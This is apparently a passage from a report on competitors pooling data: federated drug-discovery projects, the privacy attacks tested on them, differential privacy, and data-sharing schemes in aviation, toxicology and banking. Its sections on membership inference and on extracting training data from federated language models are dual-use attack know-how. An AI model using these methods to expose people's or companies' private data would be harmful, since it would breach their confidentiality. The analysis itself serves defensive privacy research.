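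The joint model still placed more than half of the ligands wrongly, though the test was hard. Boltz-2 and its competitors place around three-quarters of ligands correctly on PoseBusters, a public benchmark that also uses a limit of 2 ångströms, but Boltz-2 placed only about 36.5% correctly in the companies' structures. All the test structures came from the five companies that had supplied the training data, so another company with different chemistry might see a smaller improvement.

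There is good evidence that the improvement came from the private structures and not just from newer public data that OpenFold3 had not seen. The team fine-tuned a second copy of OpenFold3 only on public structures up to November 2025, and it did clearly worse than the joint model.

### How much came from working together?

By MELLODDY's measure, the joint model closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Good interfaces rose by 16.5 points out of a possible 64.4, and correct poses by 17.9 out of 71.1. It isn't fair to compare this with MELLODDY's typical gain for yes-or-no predictions, which was one-sixth as large, because MELLODDY's starting model already had all of one company's data, while the starting model here had none.

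A company deciding whether to join needs to know how well it could do by fine-tuning OpenFold3 on its own structures. Apheris says the joint model beat every model fine-tuned on one company's data, but it doesn't give the margin in its summary of the results. Suppose, for illustration, that the best single-company model produced good interfaces 45% of the time. Working together would then have added about 7 points, or 13% of the remaining gap to 100%. That would still be impressive, but about half as large as the headline figure.

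Gabriele Corso, chief executive of Boltz, the competitor behind Boltz-2, told reporters that the result was plausible because Boltz had also seen clear improvements after fine-tuning its models on drug companies' private data. If one company's data can produce a clear improvement, some of the 16.5-point gain probably did not require rivals to take part.

Still, working together probably helped more here than in MELLODDY. Each MELLODDY company already had about 2.1 million molecules, so adding more brought diminishing returns. Structures are much scarcer. Apheris estimates that the private structures roughly tripled the drug-relevant data available for training, and no company contributed more than a fraction of them.

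The companies were also all predicting the same thing. The position of a ligand in a protein means the same at AbbVie as at Takeda, so every structure could help train every part of the model. In MELLODDY, the companies' assays rarely matched, so they could share little more than the trunk. *Paper comment* calls this arrangement very secure but says it significantly limited what the companies could learn from one another.

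NetEase instead credits a better underlying model, more mature engineering and improved federated learning methods. These probably mattered too. MELLODDY's network was shallow, and its fingerprints held no information about a molecule's three-dimensional shape, which limited what it could learn from any amount of data. But the copy of OpenFold3 trained only on public data had the same design as the joint model and performed much worse, so the design cannot have been enough by itself. Most likely, the companies needed both a capable model and data that was new to it.

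For AI developers, this suggests asking how much data each already has and whether their records describe the same thing. A developer with only a few hundred examples of a rare failure could gain a lot from rivals' data if the rivals label such failures the same way, while one with millions of its own examples may gain little.

### Better predictions are not yet better drugs

Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, distinguish four levels of evidence for models like these. The lowest is good performance on existing data. Above it are laboratory experiments that confirm a model's predictions, forecasts made before the outcome is known, and tests against a standard set in advance for regulators. The published results of both projects are at the lowest level. They are more convincing than many results of this kind because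 the test data were private, so no public model could have memorised the answers. Apheris' claim that drug teams will waste fewer rounds of making and testing molecules is a reasonable expectation, but it has not yet been demonstrated.

Singhera and colleagues also argue that drug discovery is limited mainly by the quality and compatibility of data, not the amount. The OpenFold3 project partly supports this view, because the companies found it very hard to get their files into one format. Once they had, however, the additional structures clearly helped.

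The team did not test the joint model on public benchmarks or against the newest systems, so it is also unclear how it compares with the best private ones. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Alphabet, reports that its private system, IsoDDE, beats Boltz-2 at predicting how strongly molecules bind. AlQuraishi, whose laboratory built OpenFold3, told Scientific American that he was especially impressed by IsoDDE's predictions for molecules very different from those in its training data, which he called "the really hard problem". He took this as a sign that Isomorphic had done something new. Apheris tells customers that "It's the data, not the architecture", but a company with a better method might get similar gains without any partners.

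Public data may also catch up. OpenBind, a British government-funded project, plans to publish more than 500,000 structures of proteins with ligands within five years, about 25 times as many as the five companies used. It released its first data and model in August 2026. If OpenBind succeeds, each company will gain less from the others' older structures, although the companies' newest projects will still involve proteins and molecules that nobody else has studied.

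### From shape to binding strength

Chemists choosing between molecules need to know how tightly each one binds to its target protein, which even a perfect picture of the two together does not show. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have therefore started a second project in the network, AISB Bind. They want a model accurate enough to pick promising molecules out of a large collection before anyone tests them, and to improve ones that already look promising.

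The four companies are contributing three kinds of data: structures, precise measurements of how strongly molecules bind or act, and results from large, rapid screens. The last two resemble the data in MELLODDY, in which AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson's Janssen division both took part, and they raise the same problem of mismatched assays. The partners hope that structures will help, because they give the model physical information about why one molecule binds better than another.

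AISB Bind is still in training. It will help test why the OpenFold3 project did so well, because it combines a modern model with MELLODDY's kind of measurements. If it improves on what each company can do alone by only a few per cent, the mismatch between assays was probably a bigger obstacle for MELLODDY than its simple model.

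## What can a shared model still reveal?

A shared model can reveal whether a particular molecule was in the training data, even though no company sends its data to anyone. MELLODDY's partners confirmed this by attacking a model of the same kind. Secure aggregation hid which company a molecule came from, but that protection weakens when the group is small or when a company joins or leaves.

### Why an update carries traces of the data

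An update depends on the records used to compute it, and in MELLODDY's trunk the link is very direct. Each weight in the first layer connects one fingerprint position, $x_i$, to one of the trunk's internal units. For a single molecule, the gradient of that weight is the value at the position multiplied by an error signal for the unit:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{ij}} = x_i\, \delta_j$$

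Suppose a fingerprint has only four positions, with the values 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the error signal is 0.3. The gradients are then 0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0. Anyone who sees them can read off the fingerprint, because the non-zero gradients are in the same positions as the fingerprint's 1s.

*Collaborative Drug Discovery* (Pejo, Remeli and colleagues, 2022), the study behind MELLODDY's risk analysis, assumes that a rival could then identify the molecule from its fingerprint. It cites earlier research that recovered chemical structures from fingerprints with reasonable accuracy. A real update mixes the traces of many molecules, but the fingerprints in the study's data had, on average, fewer than 70 of their 32,000 positions set to 1, so the traces of a few molecules barely overlap.

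The finished model also keeps traces of its training data, because it tends to respond a little differently to records it learned from than to new ones. RTAU's *privacy attacks in federated learning* (2024), a post from a British government unit for responsible technology, points out that trained models are vulnerable even when the training process is completely protected. Secure aggregation protects only the training process, so it doesn't remove this vulnerability.

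### What a rival could find out

**Membership inference** means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) calls it arguably the simplest privacy breach. A drug company could check a molecule from one of its own projects and learn that a competitor had tested it too, which suggests that both are pursuing similar drugs. The company can only check molecules it already has in mind.

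**Reconstruction** means rebuilding the record itself, which would give a rival the structure of a molecule it had never seen, perhaps before the owner had patented it. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, reports that such attacks become much less effective on combined updates as the number of participants and their batch sizes grow.

**Property inference** means learning a general fact about the data that the model was never meant to predict. A rival might find out that a company in the group had started testing a new family of molecules. According to the same survey, someone who watches the joint model from one training round to the next can learn when records with a certain property first appear in the data.

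MELLODDY's partners concentrated on membership inference because it needs the least leaked information to succeed. Pejo and colleagues reason that if this attack fails, more ambitious ones probably will too, though they offer this as an empirical argument, not a proof.

### How the partners attacked their own design

Pejo and colleagues divided ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and test results, among ten imaginary companies, the smallest with 256 molecules and the largest with 68,359. They trained a joint trunk and tried two attacks on it.

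The first attack uses the updates. The attacker picks a molecule, finds the positions set to 1 in its fingerprint, and checks whether most of the weights attached to each position have non-zero gradients. If every position passes, the attacker concludes that the molecule was in the batch. The attack needs no training data and very little computing. On the combined update of all ten companies, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It never missed a molecule that was there, but about a quarter of its positive answers were wrong.

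Oldenhof and colleagues put the accuracy of membership inference on a single company's update above 90%. They gave this risk the highest severity because a successful attack could disclose a company's business strategy. With secure aggregation, a participant can attack only the total of the companies' updates, which can reveal that a company in the group used a molecule but not which one. The server's operator cannot read the total, so it cannot carry out even this attack.

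The second attack needs only the finished trunk. The attacker trains an imitation of the trunk on similar data, then trains a classifier to tell from the imitation's output whether the imitation was trained on a given molecule. This classifier was right 62% of the time when applied to the real trunk.

Pejo and colleagues calculate a 93% chance that at least one of the two attacks succeeds. This overstates the danger because the calculation treats each attack's accuracy as its chance of success and assumes that the attacks are independent. By the same method, guessing with two coin flips would have a 75% chance of at least one success.

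The 82% figure probably overstates the risk in the real project as well. A typical MELLODDY company had roughly 26,000 to 42,000 molecules in each batch. In a batch that large, most fingerprint positions would be one in at least one molecule, so the first attack would flag nearly everything. Pejo and colleagues found that its accuracy fell as batches grew, and warn that their attacks may perform differently on private data.

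### When a company joins or leaves

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what only while the group stays the same. In the earlier example, the updates of companies A, B and C added up to 6. If C leaves and the other two send the same updates again, the total is 7. Anyone who sees both totals can work out C's update:

$$6 - 7 = -1$$

In practice, the other updates change from round to round, so the subtraction is not exact, but an attacker can use statistics instead. Pejo and colleagues ran 30 passes through the data with all ten imaginary companies, removed one, and ran 30 more. During each pass, they tested for a molecule that belonged to the removed company. The test detected it in 26 of the first 30 passes and in none of the last 30. If removing the company had made no difference, the chance of such a result would have been about 4 in 10 trillion.

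An attacker can learn the same thing when a company joins. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups. If three leave together, an attacker learns that one of the three probably had the molecule, but not which one. This makes the attacker's conclusion less specific but doesn't prevent it, and a company that goes bankrupt or has a technical failure may not be able to wait for two others to leave with it.

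### Differential privacy, and why MELLODDY rejected it

Differential privacy would limit what an attacker could infer from the model, whatever else the attacker knew. Imagine two data sets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one contains an extra molecule. A training procedure $M$ that involves some randomness is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $E$,

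$$P[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely one record can make any result. When ε is zero, the record makes no difference, so nobody can learn anything about it. The second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Pejo and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of molecules.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a molecule was in the training data. The table shows the most confident the rival could become after seeing the model, if we ignore δ.

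| ε | Largest change in likelihood, $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest possible confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 7.3 | about 1,480 times | 99.9% |
| 184,365 | a number with about 80,000 digits | practically 100% |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may achieve far less, so researchers often work with ε values well above 1. Bertoli (2026) tested membership inference on federated genomics models in an exercise run by NIST, the American standards institute, and calls an ε of 200 low privacy and an ε of 10 high privacy.

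To train a model this way, developers cap each record's influence on the gradient and then add random noise. In federated learning, each participant can add noise to its own update. NIST explains that this protects the finished model even if the server's operator is malicious, as long as everyone adds the noise correctly. More noise generally makes the model less accurate.

Pejo and colleagues tried adding noise when training on the whole ChEMBL data set in one place, which should be easier than federated training. A little noise slightly improved the model's performance on new molecules, but gave an ε of 184,365, which guarantees almost no privacy. Ten times as much noise brought ε down to 7.3 but made the model useless.

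The result might have been less bad at MELLODDY's scale, because the companies had nearly 70 times as many molecules and noise of a given size matters less when more records contribute to each update. But hiding single molecules would not have solved the problem of a company leaving. That requires enough noise to hide a company's entire contribution, which, with only ten companies, would also hide most of what they could learn from one another.

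The partners looked for less demanding defences. Larger batches and randomly ignoring some inputs during training both helped. In the ChEMBL tests, setting very small gradient entries to zero worked best. It left the attack on updates no better than guessing and reduced the attack on the trunk to 54%, while the model's accuracy rose from 71% to 73%.

MELLODDY's method of sending the same random subset of entries also made the attack on updates no better than guessing, as long as companies sent no more than 60% of the entries. However, the model's accuracy fell to about 54%. The real joint models still beat the companies' own, so their loss of accuracy must have been much smaller, or the extra data made up for it. These defences stopped two known attacks, but none comes with a guarantee, and a better attack might get through.

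### Identifying molecules from predictions alone

A company may also want to publish its model or sell predictions from it. In *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy*, Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2025) tested what customers could learn by submitting molecules and seeing the model's raw scores, but not its weights. They used four public data sets and six ways of describing molecules to a model, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

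In one of Krüger and colleagues' attacks, the attacker trains ten imitation models on similar data, some with the molecule in question and some without, then checks which group's confidence in its prediction is closer to the real model's. The researchers focused on how many molecules an attacker could identify without any false alarms.

One typical model, trained on 859 molecules, predicted whether a molecule could pass from the blood into the brain. The attack identified 23 of the training molecules, compared with 2 by chance. Adding a second attack raised the total to 53, or about 6%. When the researchers allowed ten false alarms, the first attack alone identified 100 molecules, compared with 10 by chance.

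The exposed six per cent came mostly from the rarer class of molecules. In this case, that class was molecules that could not enter the brain, and it accounted for 21 of the 23 exposed. When a company screens a large collection for activity against a protein, the rarer class is usually the active molecules, which are the ones it most wants to hide. Molecules unlike the rest of the training data were also easier to identify, and these may be a company's newest chemistry.

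The models trained on larger data sets leaked a smaller share of their training molecules. Models that represent a molecule as a network of atoms and bonds leaked least. Their typical identification rate was about two-thirds lower than that of the other models, with no general loss of accuracy. MELLODDY represented molecules as fingerprints, which leaked more.

The attacker needs data similar to the model's training data. Krüger and colleagues acknowledge that public collections often lack the unusual molecules in private ones. But a competitor in the same field is more likely than an outsider to have similar molecules. In MELLODDY, this attack would have been difficult because each company kept its head private, so rivals had no predictions to examine. The attack becomes a serious concern once a company opens its model to customers.

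### Language models can repeat what they learn

Incident reports and red-teaming records are mostly text, so AI developers have more to learn from attacks on federated language models. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four participants jointly fine-tune language models on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Each email appeared only once in training. One participant then tried to extract the others' emails from the joint model.

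In the main test, the attacker gave the model the first 80% of an email and let it write the rest. The researchers took the best 30% of these completions and counted the personal details, such as names, phone numbers and dates, in the original endings. A model with eight billion parameters (weights) correctly reproduced 44 of the 118 details, compared with 14 of 84 after only three rounds of training. Larger models leaked more, and an attacker who compared successive versions of the joint model could increase the leakage by a further 13%.

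The attacker had a large advantage in this test, yet only about 1.5% of the eight-billion-parameter model's completions were nearly identical to the original. But the attack used only the joint model, which every participant receives, so secure aggregation would not have stopped it. Differential privacy reduced the leakage significantly but made the model worse at its task.

A server operator who can see individual updates can mount a stronger attack. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, use the same fact as the fingerprint example, that a layer's gradient is built from the layer's inputs. The attacker runs a suspected text through the model, records the inputs to a certain layer, and checks whether a combination of the entries in the update can reproduce them. If the match is almost exact, the text was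 in the batch.

With 30 participants and models of up to 14 billion parameters, this attack worked almost perfectly in most tests, using an update from a single round. On the two largest models, earlier attacks did little better than guessing. Each batch had only 16 texts. The basic method relies on an update containing fewer inputs than the layer has dimensions, so much larger batches should make the attack harder.

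Deng and colleagues report that the attack survives even strong differential privacy. *FISGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, also finds the attack highly effective and argues that adding enough noise to stop it could make the model even less useful. It adds that secure aggregation hides the individual updates this attack needs.

### Why a small group offers little anonymity

If a company subtracts its own update from the total and detects a molecule in the rest, the molecule could belong to any of nine other companies in a group of ten, but only four in a group of five. Patents, clinical trials and job advertisements show roughly what each company works on, so if only one of the four is active in the relevant disease, the company can identify the owner. Five or six AI developers would have the same problem. If a report describes a failure in a type of product that only one of them sells,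 removing the developer's name does very little to hide its identity.

Larger groups protect each participant's update less than one might expect. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested whether a server's operator who saw only the sum of updates from 60 to 90 participants could tell which of two possible updates one participant had sent. With a model of just 210 weights, the operator could get both the false-alarm and miss rates down to about 0.5%.

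The other participants' updates act as noise that hides the one under attack. But an update has many entries, and the attacker can combine small clues from all of them. Ngo and colleagues estimate how far apart the two most distinguishable updates are, relative to this noise, as

$$\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ is the number of other participants. Good privacy requires a small Δ. With 210 weights and 59 other participants, it is at least 3.8, and with only four others, it would be at least 14.5. Pejo and colleagues give an example of a trunk with 192 million weights, for which nine others would give a value above 9,000. The estimate is meant for large groups, so the last two figures are only rough, but it is clear that nine companies cannot hide a tenth by numbers alone.

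This was a demanding test of secure aggregation because the attacker knew both candidate updates exactly and could simulate what the other participants would typically send. A drug company would rarely know a rival's data well enough to compute a complete candidate update. The result means that adding updates together does not guarantee privacy, but rivals may still find the combined updates hard to separate in practice.

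### Mathematics, contracts and audits

MELLODDY's protections offered different kinds of assurance, and some that look purely technical also depended on the companies keeping their word.

| Protection | Rests on | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise masks that hide each update | Cryptography | Faulty software, or nine companies working together against the tenth |
| Common mask that hides the total from the server's operator | Cryptography and contract | One company giving the operator the mask |
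| Large batches and incomplete updates | Tests against known attacks | A better attack |
| Joining or leaving only in groups | Contract | A breach, a bankruptcy or a technical failure |
| Running only approved code | Audit and review | A flaw that the reviewers missed |

The risk analysis also assumed that every company would follow the agreed procedure, even if it tried to learn what it could from the results. Oldenhof and colleagues justify this partly by the audits and partly by arguing that a company that tampered with its training data would damage its own model most.

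Contracts work best when a breach is visible, as when a company leaves early. However, each company has its own copy of the trunk and can run membership inference on it without sending the others any messages. A contract can forbid this, but the other companies would have almost no way of detecting it. Differential privacy is the only one of these methods that could guarantee a limit on what such a company learns, and the partners had found the loss of accuracy it caused unacceptable.

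## How else have competitors shared safety data?

Competitors in other fields have shared safety data in several ways, most of them technically simpler than federated learning. Drug companies have given thousands of animal studies to a neutral organisation and exchanged trained models and predictions. American airlines pool their flight data through a non-profit operator, and banks are looking for ways to catch criminals who spread their money across several banks. These schemes rely more on a trusted operator and firm rules about how members may use the data than on cryptography.

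### Pooling animal studies

Drug companies must test a new drug on animals for signs of harm before they test it on people. In 2008, drug company scientists saw how much could be learned from their companies' old animal studies, and they went on to start eTOX, a European project that collected 8,196 of them. Its successor, eTRANSAFE, ran from 2017 to 2023. Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *eTRANSAFE* that thirteen drug companies contributed almost 10,000 studies that were not available anywhere else. These studies included the results for each animal, whereas eTOX had held only summaries.

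The project's software, ToxHub, links these studies to records of side effects in patients, so a user can check which animal results predicted harm to people. For example, Sanz and colleagues looked up four kinase inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs that often damage the skin. They found that rats developed some of the same severe skin problems as patients, while monkeys were less sensitive. Many of the companies now use ToxHub in their daily work, which suggests that it is useful, though a count of the harmful drugs they dropped earlier because of it would be stronger evidence.

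The companies gave their studies to Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit that acted as the honest broker, a neutral party that holds competitors' contributions and releases only what they have agreed to share. Each company still owned its data and decided who could see it. At first, the companies allowed very little access. Halfway through the project, the other members could not see 91% of the donated data, mainly for legal reasons (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021, *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management*).

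The partners' answer was to share only part of each study. A company would release everything that happened to the animals but leave out the drug's structure and name, the protein and disease it targeted, and the company's own name. A study shared this way still helps researchers learn which species are sensitive to which kinds of harm. A company that sees a rare effect in one of its own drugs can also search for it in other companies' studies, then ask the owner of a matching study for more details in confidence.

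Pognan and colleagues also point out that data become less sensitive as they age. They recommend that companies deposit their studies immediately, even if nobody else may see them yet, and change the access rules later. AI developers could do the same with incident reports, because details of an unreleased model are much less sensitive once a newer model has replaced it.

### The animals that received no drug

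A standard animal study has three groups that receive different doses of the drug and a control group that receives none. The control animals' records contain no information about the company's drug, so they are much easier to share. The VICT3R project, which grew out of eTRANSAFE, collects these records so that companies can reuse them as "virtual control groups" in new studies. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* says that the project brings together 37 organisations and gathered over 100,000 animal records in its first year. Pompeu Fabra University in Spain is the honest broker. If virtual groups could replace all the controls in a study, companies would need up to 25% fewer animals.

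Bringezu's *VICT3R Virtual Control Groups* describes how four companies reanalysed 28 old studies to show that this is safe, replacing the real control animals with records of similar ones. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, has provisionally accepted the method in its *Draft Qualification opinion for Virtual Control Groups* (2026), but only for early rat studies that help companies choose doses for later, more rigorous ones. In all eight rat studies the agency considered, the new analysis gave the same highest safe dose as the original. Some findings disappeared and a few new ones appeared, but none of these changes would have affected the choice of dose.

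The draft gives companies a reason to take part, because they can use the pooled records to save money on their own studies. The agency calls it "a blueprint for future applications", according to RAPS's *EMA proposes new method to reduce animal drug testing*. The agency has also advised the project to try next to replace all the control animals in the more rigorous studies.

### Exchanging models instead of data

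*A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes a 2025 exercise in which four companies, BASF, Merck Healthcare KGaA, Novartis and Sanofi, tried sharing trained models. The exercise used the Ames test, in which a laboratory exposes bacteria to a substance to see whether it causes mutations. Regulators require this test, so all four companies had results from it and revealed nothing confidential by saying so.

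Each company trained a simple model that computes a weighted score from 500 features of a molecule's structure. It exported the weights, and the average and spread of each feature in its training data, as ordinary text that staff could read before sending. Each company could email its file once, whereas MELLODDY's companies had to stay connected for more than a thousand rounds of training.

Pompeu Fabra University, again the honest broker, combined the four models by majority vote, counting a substance as mutagenic if at least three models predicted that it was. The university tested the models on 2,442 published substances that none of the companies had used in training. To help find these without revealing its own list, each company ran a program on its own computers that marked which substances in a larger public collection were also on its list.

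The table converts the published error rates into approximate numbers of substances. The score in the last column is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

| Model | Mutagens caught, out of 1,048 | Harmless substances flagged, out of 1,394 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 765 | 362 | 0.47 |
| Company B | 828 | 739 | 0.27 |
| Company C | 377 | 181 | 0.27 |
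| Company D | 671 | 390 | 0.36 |
| Majority vote | 734 | 265 | **0.51** |
| Flagged by any model | 985 | 892 | 0.36 |

Company A had contributed nearly 7,000 compounds and the others between 1,000 and 1,250 each, so it had the least to gain. Compared with its own model, the vote flagged about 100 fewer harmless substances but missed about 30 more mutagens, which might not be an improvement for a company that mainly wants to catch dangerous substances. Such a company could instead investigate anything that at least one model flags, which would catch 94% of the mutagens but also raise many false alarms.

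The university also tried three machine-learning methods for combining the votes. All three had exactly the same error rates as company A's model, which suggests that they mostly learned to follow that model's votes.

The models did much worse on the companies' own compounds. Each company tested the other three companies' models on compounds it had not used for training, and the majority vote scored only between 0.15 and 0.33. In practice a company would add its own model to the vote and do better, but the low scores suggest that competitors' models contain little information about the molecules a company cares about most.

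*A Simple Framework* overstates the method's security when it says confidentiality is guaranteed "beyond any doubt". If a set contains 1,000 molecules and the average for a yes-or-no feature is 0.001, exactly one molecule has that feature. Krüger and colleagues also identified training molecules using only a model's predictions, and here the companies shared the whole model. The four companies evidently considered the risk acceptable, since they later published their models for anyone to download.

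### Learning from labels on public molecules

Lhasa's Effiris platform lets companies learn from each other's models without exchanging them. It predicts whether a molecule will act on proteins linked to side effects. The method, known as knowledge distillation, has four steps:

1. Each company trains a private "teacher" model on its own data.
2. The teacher predicts whether each of more than 300,000 public molecules will act on a certain protein.
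3. Lhasa combines the predictions from all the companies and keeps the most confident ones, ideally 10,000 active molecules and 10,000 inactive ones.
4. A new "student" model learns from these labelled molecules, and each company can train it further on its own data.

The companies never send their molecules, test results or model weights to each other. In principle, they could use different kinds of model, because they only have to combine predictions. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology*, written by scientists at Roche, acknowledges a small risk that the confidence scores reveal something about a company's data. A very confident prediction about an unusual molecule, for example, might suggest that the company has tested similar ones. But Lhasa does not tell members which company made which prediction, and the molecules they make predictions about are already public.

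Lhasa Limited's *Using privacy-preserving federated learning to enable pre-competitive cross-industry knowledge sharing* reports tests on eight proteins. A student model trained only on the labels met a low bar for usefulness, a score above 0.2 on the table's scale, for six of them. It missed that bar for the other two because the companies' private data were too one-sided. When Lhasa added the labels to public data for the six proteins, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.54. The share of molecules that the models could predict with reasonable confidence rose more, from 50% to 71%.

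Lhasa also organised a hackathon in which seven companies tried the platform. Roche published its own results, which are less favourable. It trained models for five proteins on molecules it had tested before 2020, then used them to predict the results for newer ones. Adding the shared labels again increased the range of molecules the platform could handle, but did not reliably improve accuracy. Roche's own models were the most accurate for two proteins, Effiris models refined on Roche's data were for two others, and the two kinds performed about equally on the fifth.

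The comparison was somewhat unfair to both sides. Roche scored Effiris only on molecules the platform could predict with confidence, while scoring its own models on every molecule. But Roche could adjust its own models' settings, which the hackathon's rules did not allow for Effiris.

Two weaknesses of the method probably explain much of the result. The student learns from predictions, so it also learns the teachers' mistakes. The public molecules also did not resemble Roche's very closely, so their labels contained little that Roche needed. Roche's scientists expect smaller companies to benefit more. Sabnis and Delaunois, two scientists at UCB, a member of the Effiris group, say in *Data-driven federated learning in drug discovery with knowledge distillation* (2025) that a later study with eight companies produced better models than any company's data alone.

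Across these toxicology projects, the largest contributors have tended to gain least, and sharing has widened the range of predictions more than it has improved their accuracy. Sharing also cannot supply data that nobody has. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) points out that the whole industry has too few observations in some areas, such as how drugs move through a living body. AI developers could have the same problem with the rarest and most serious incidents.

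### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA pilots.

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by asking pilots to report their mistakes. But pilots did not want to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports as a neutral party. NASA still runs the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with money from the FAA.

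Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. An expert reads each report and removes anything that could identify who wrote it, but keeps the details of what happened. *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, says the system now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. If a report points to a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer. It has sent more than 8,150 of these alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA also publishes the anonymous reports in a database that anyone can search.

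In return for reporting a mistake, people avoid a fine or licence suspension if the FAA later finds that they broke a rule. This applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, they must also have sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it, and the FAA must not have found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years. A separate regulation prevents the FAA from using the reports as evidence for penalties, again except for accidents and crimes.

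This protection seems to make people more honest. ACSF (2026), an American foundation for charter flight safety, runs a similar programme and says that crews describe their own errors more fully because their reports do not lead to punishment. However, it warns that the reports are better for finding dangers than for measuring whether flying has become safer. A rise in reports could mean more dangerous events or more people willing to report them. AI developers would face the same problem if they counted voluntary incident reports to measure safety.

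### Flight data from rival airlines

Pilots can only report what they notice. An aircraft's recorders also show smaller problems, such as a landing approach that was slightly too fast, and a pattern may become clear only when analysts combine data from many airlines. In 2007 the FAA and the industry started a programme to do this, called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that operates ASIAS, says the programme began with four airlines and now has 46, which account for over 99% of US airline operations.

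Airlines provide data from their flight recorders and safety reports from their crews. MITRE removes identifying details and combines these records with radar tracks, weather and air traffic data. ASIAS describes the result as a complete "flight story". For example, an analyst can see that many aircraft received a collision warning near the same airport and read what the crews wrote about it. Participants receive findings about the whole system, but not other airlines' records. Agreements with the airlines set out how MITRE may use the data, and nobody may use the data for punishment. NBAA, which represents American business aviation, says MITRE's position as a trusted third party reassures operators who worry about privacy.

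It is hard to measure how many accidents ASIAS has prevented. MITRE's *Asia Pacific Nations Collaborate to Improve Aviation Safety* says that people credit it with "dramatically improving" the safety of American airlines, but MITRE runs the programme, and accidents were already rare when it began. The programme was started because investigators had few crashes left to learn from and needed to find hazards in ordinary flights. Four governments and 12 aviation organisations in the Asia-Pacific region found the idea convincing enough to start a similar project with MITRE's help in 2017.

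Collecting the data does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing records from October 2021 to December 2024 and counted 15,214 times that a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had this information before the crash but had not moved the helicopter route.

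### Catching criminals who use several banks

Money launderers often move funds through accounts at many banks so that each bank sees only a few harmless-looking payments. Together, the banks could spot the pattern, but they compete for customers, and privacy laws restrict what they can tell one another.

The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, tested the benefits of cooperation between banks in Project Aurora. The test, reported in 2023, used artificial payment data with money-laundering networks hidden in it. Analysis of the connections between accounts at different banks detected up to three times as much laundering as the usual method, in which each bank applies fixed rules to its own payments. It also produced up to 80% fewer false alarms. Some of this gain probably came from replacing the fixed rules with better analysis, which a bank could do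 by itself.

The payment network Swift ran a trial that better isolates the effect of cooperation. In 2025 it reported on experiments in which 13 banks used federated learning on 10 million artificial transactions. The joint model was twice as good at finding known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data. Real criminals adapt to banks' methods, so the gains in practice could be smaller.

Banks in Singapore now share customer information directly instead. The country's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, launched a platform called COSMIC in April 2024 with six large banks. The banks share names because they need to know which customer is suspicious, but the scheme limits when they may do so. A customer must show several warning signs, and the case must involve one of three serious risks, such as the misuse of shell companies. A bank can then ask another bank about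 the customer or warn that bank. Singapore changed its law to permit this and to protect banks from being sued if they share information carefully and in good faith.

### Where regulators made the difference

Most of these schemes have an operator that does not compete with the members and cannot punish them. *eTRANSAFE* (Sarntivijai, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022) says that an honest broker should be transparent, secure, free of conflicts of interest and already known to at least some of the members. It finds that trust comes more easily when the broker is a non-profit, as Lhasa, Pompeu Fabra University and MITRE are. It also recommends that senior managers sign one common agreement at the start, so that a company's lawyers do not have to approve every contribution.

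Even with a good broker, members are tempted to hold back data. Sarntivijai and colleagues describe a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each member does best by contributing as little as possible, because its risk grows with the amount it shares while it benefits from everyone else's data. NASA's reporting system avoids this because pilots gain protection from each report they file, whereas a drug company that adds another study to a shared database mostly takes on more risk.

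Regulators can make companies more willing to share data. The FAA gives up some of its power to punish, the European Medicines Agency is offering to accept studies with fewer animals, and Singapore removed a legal risk. American law similarly protects companies that share warnings about cyber-attacks.

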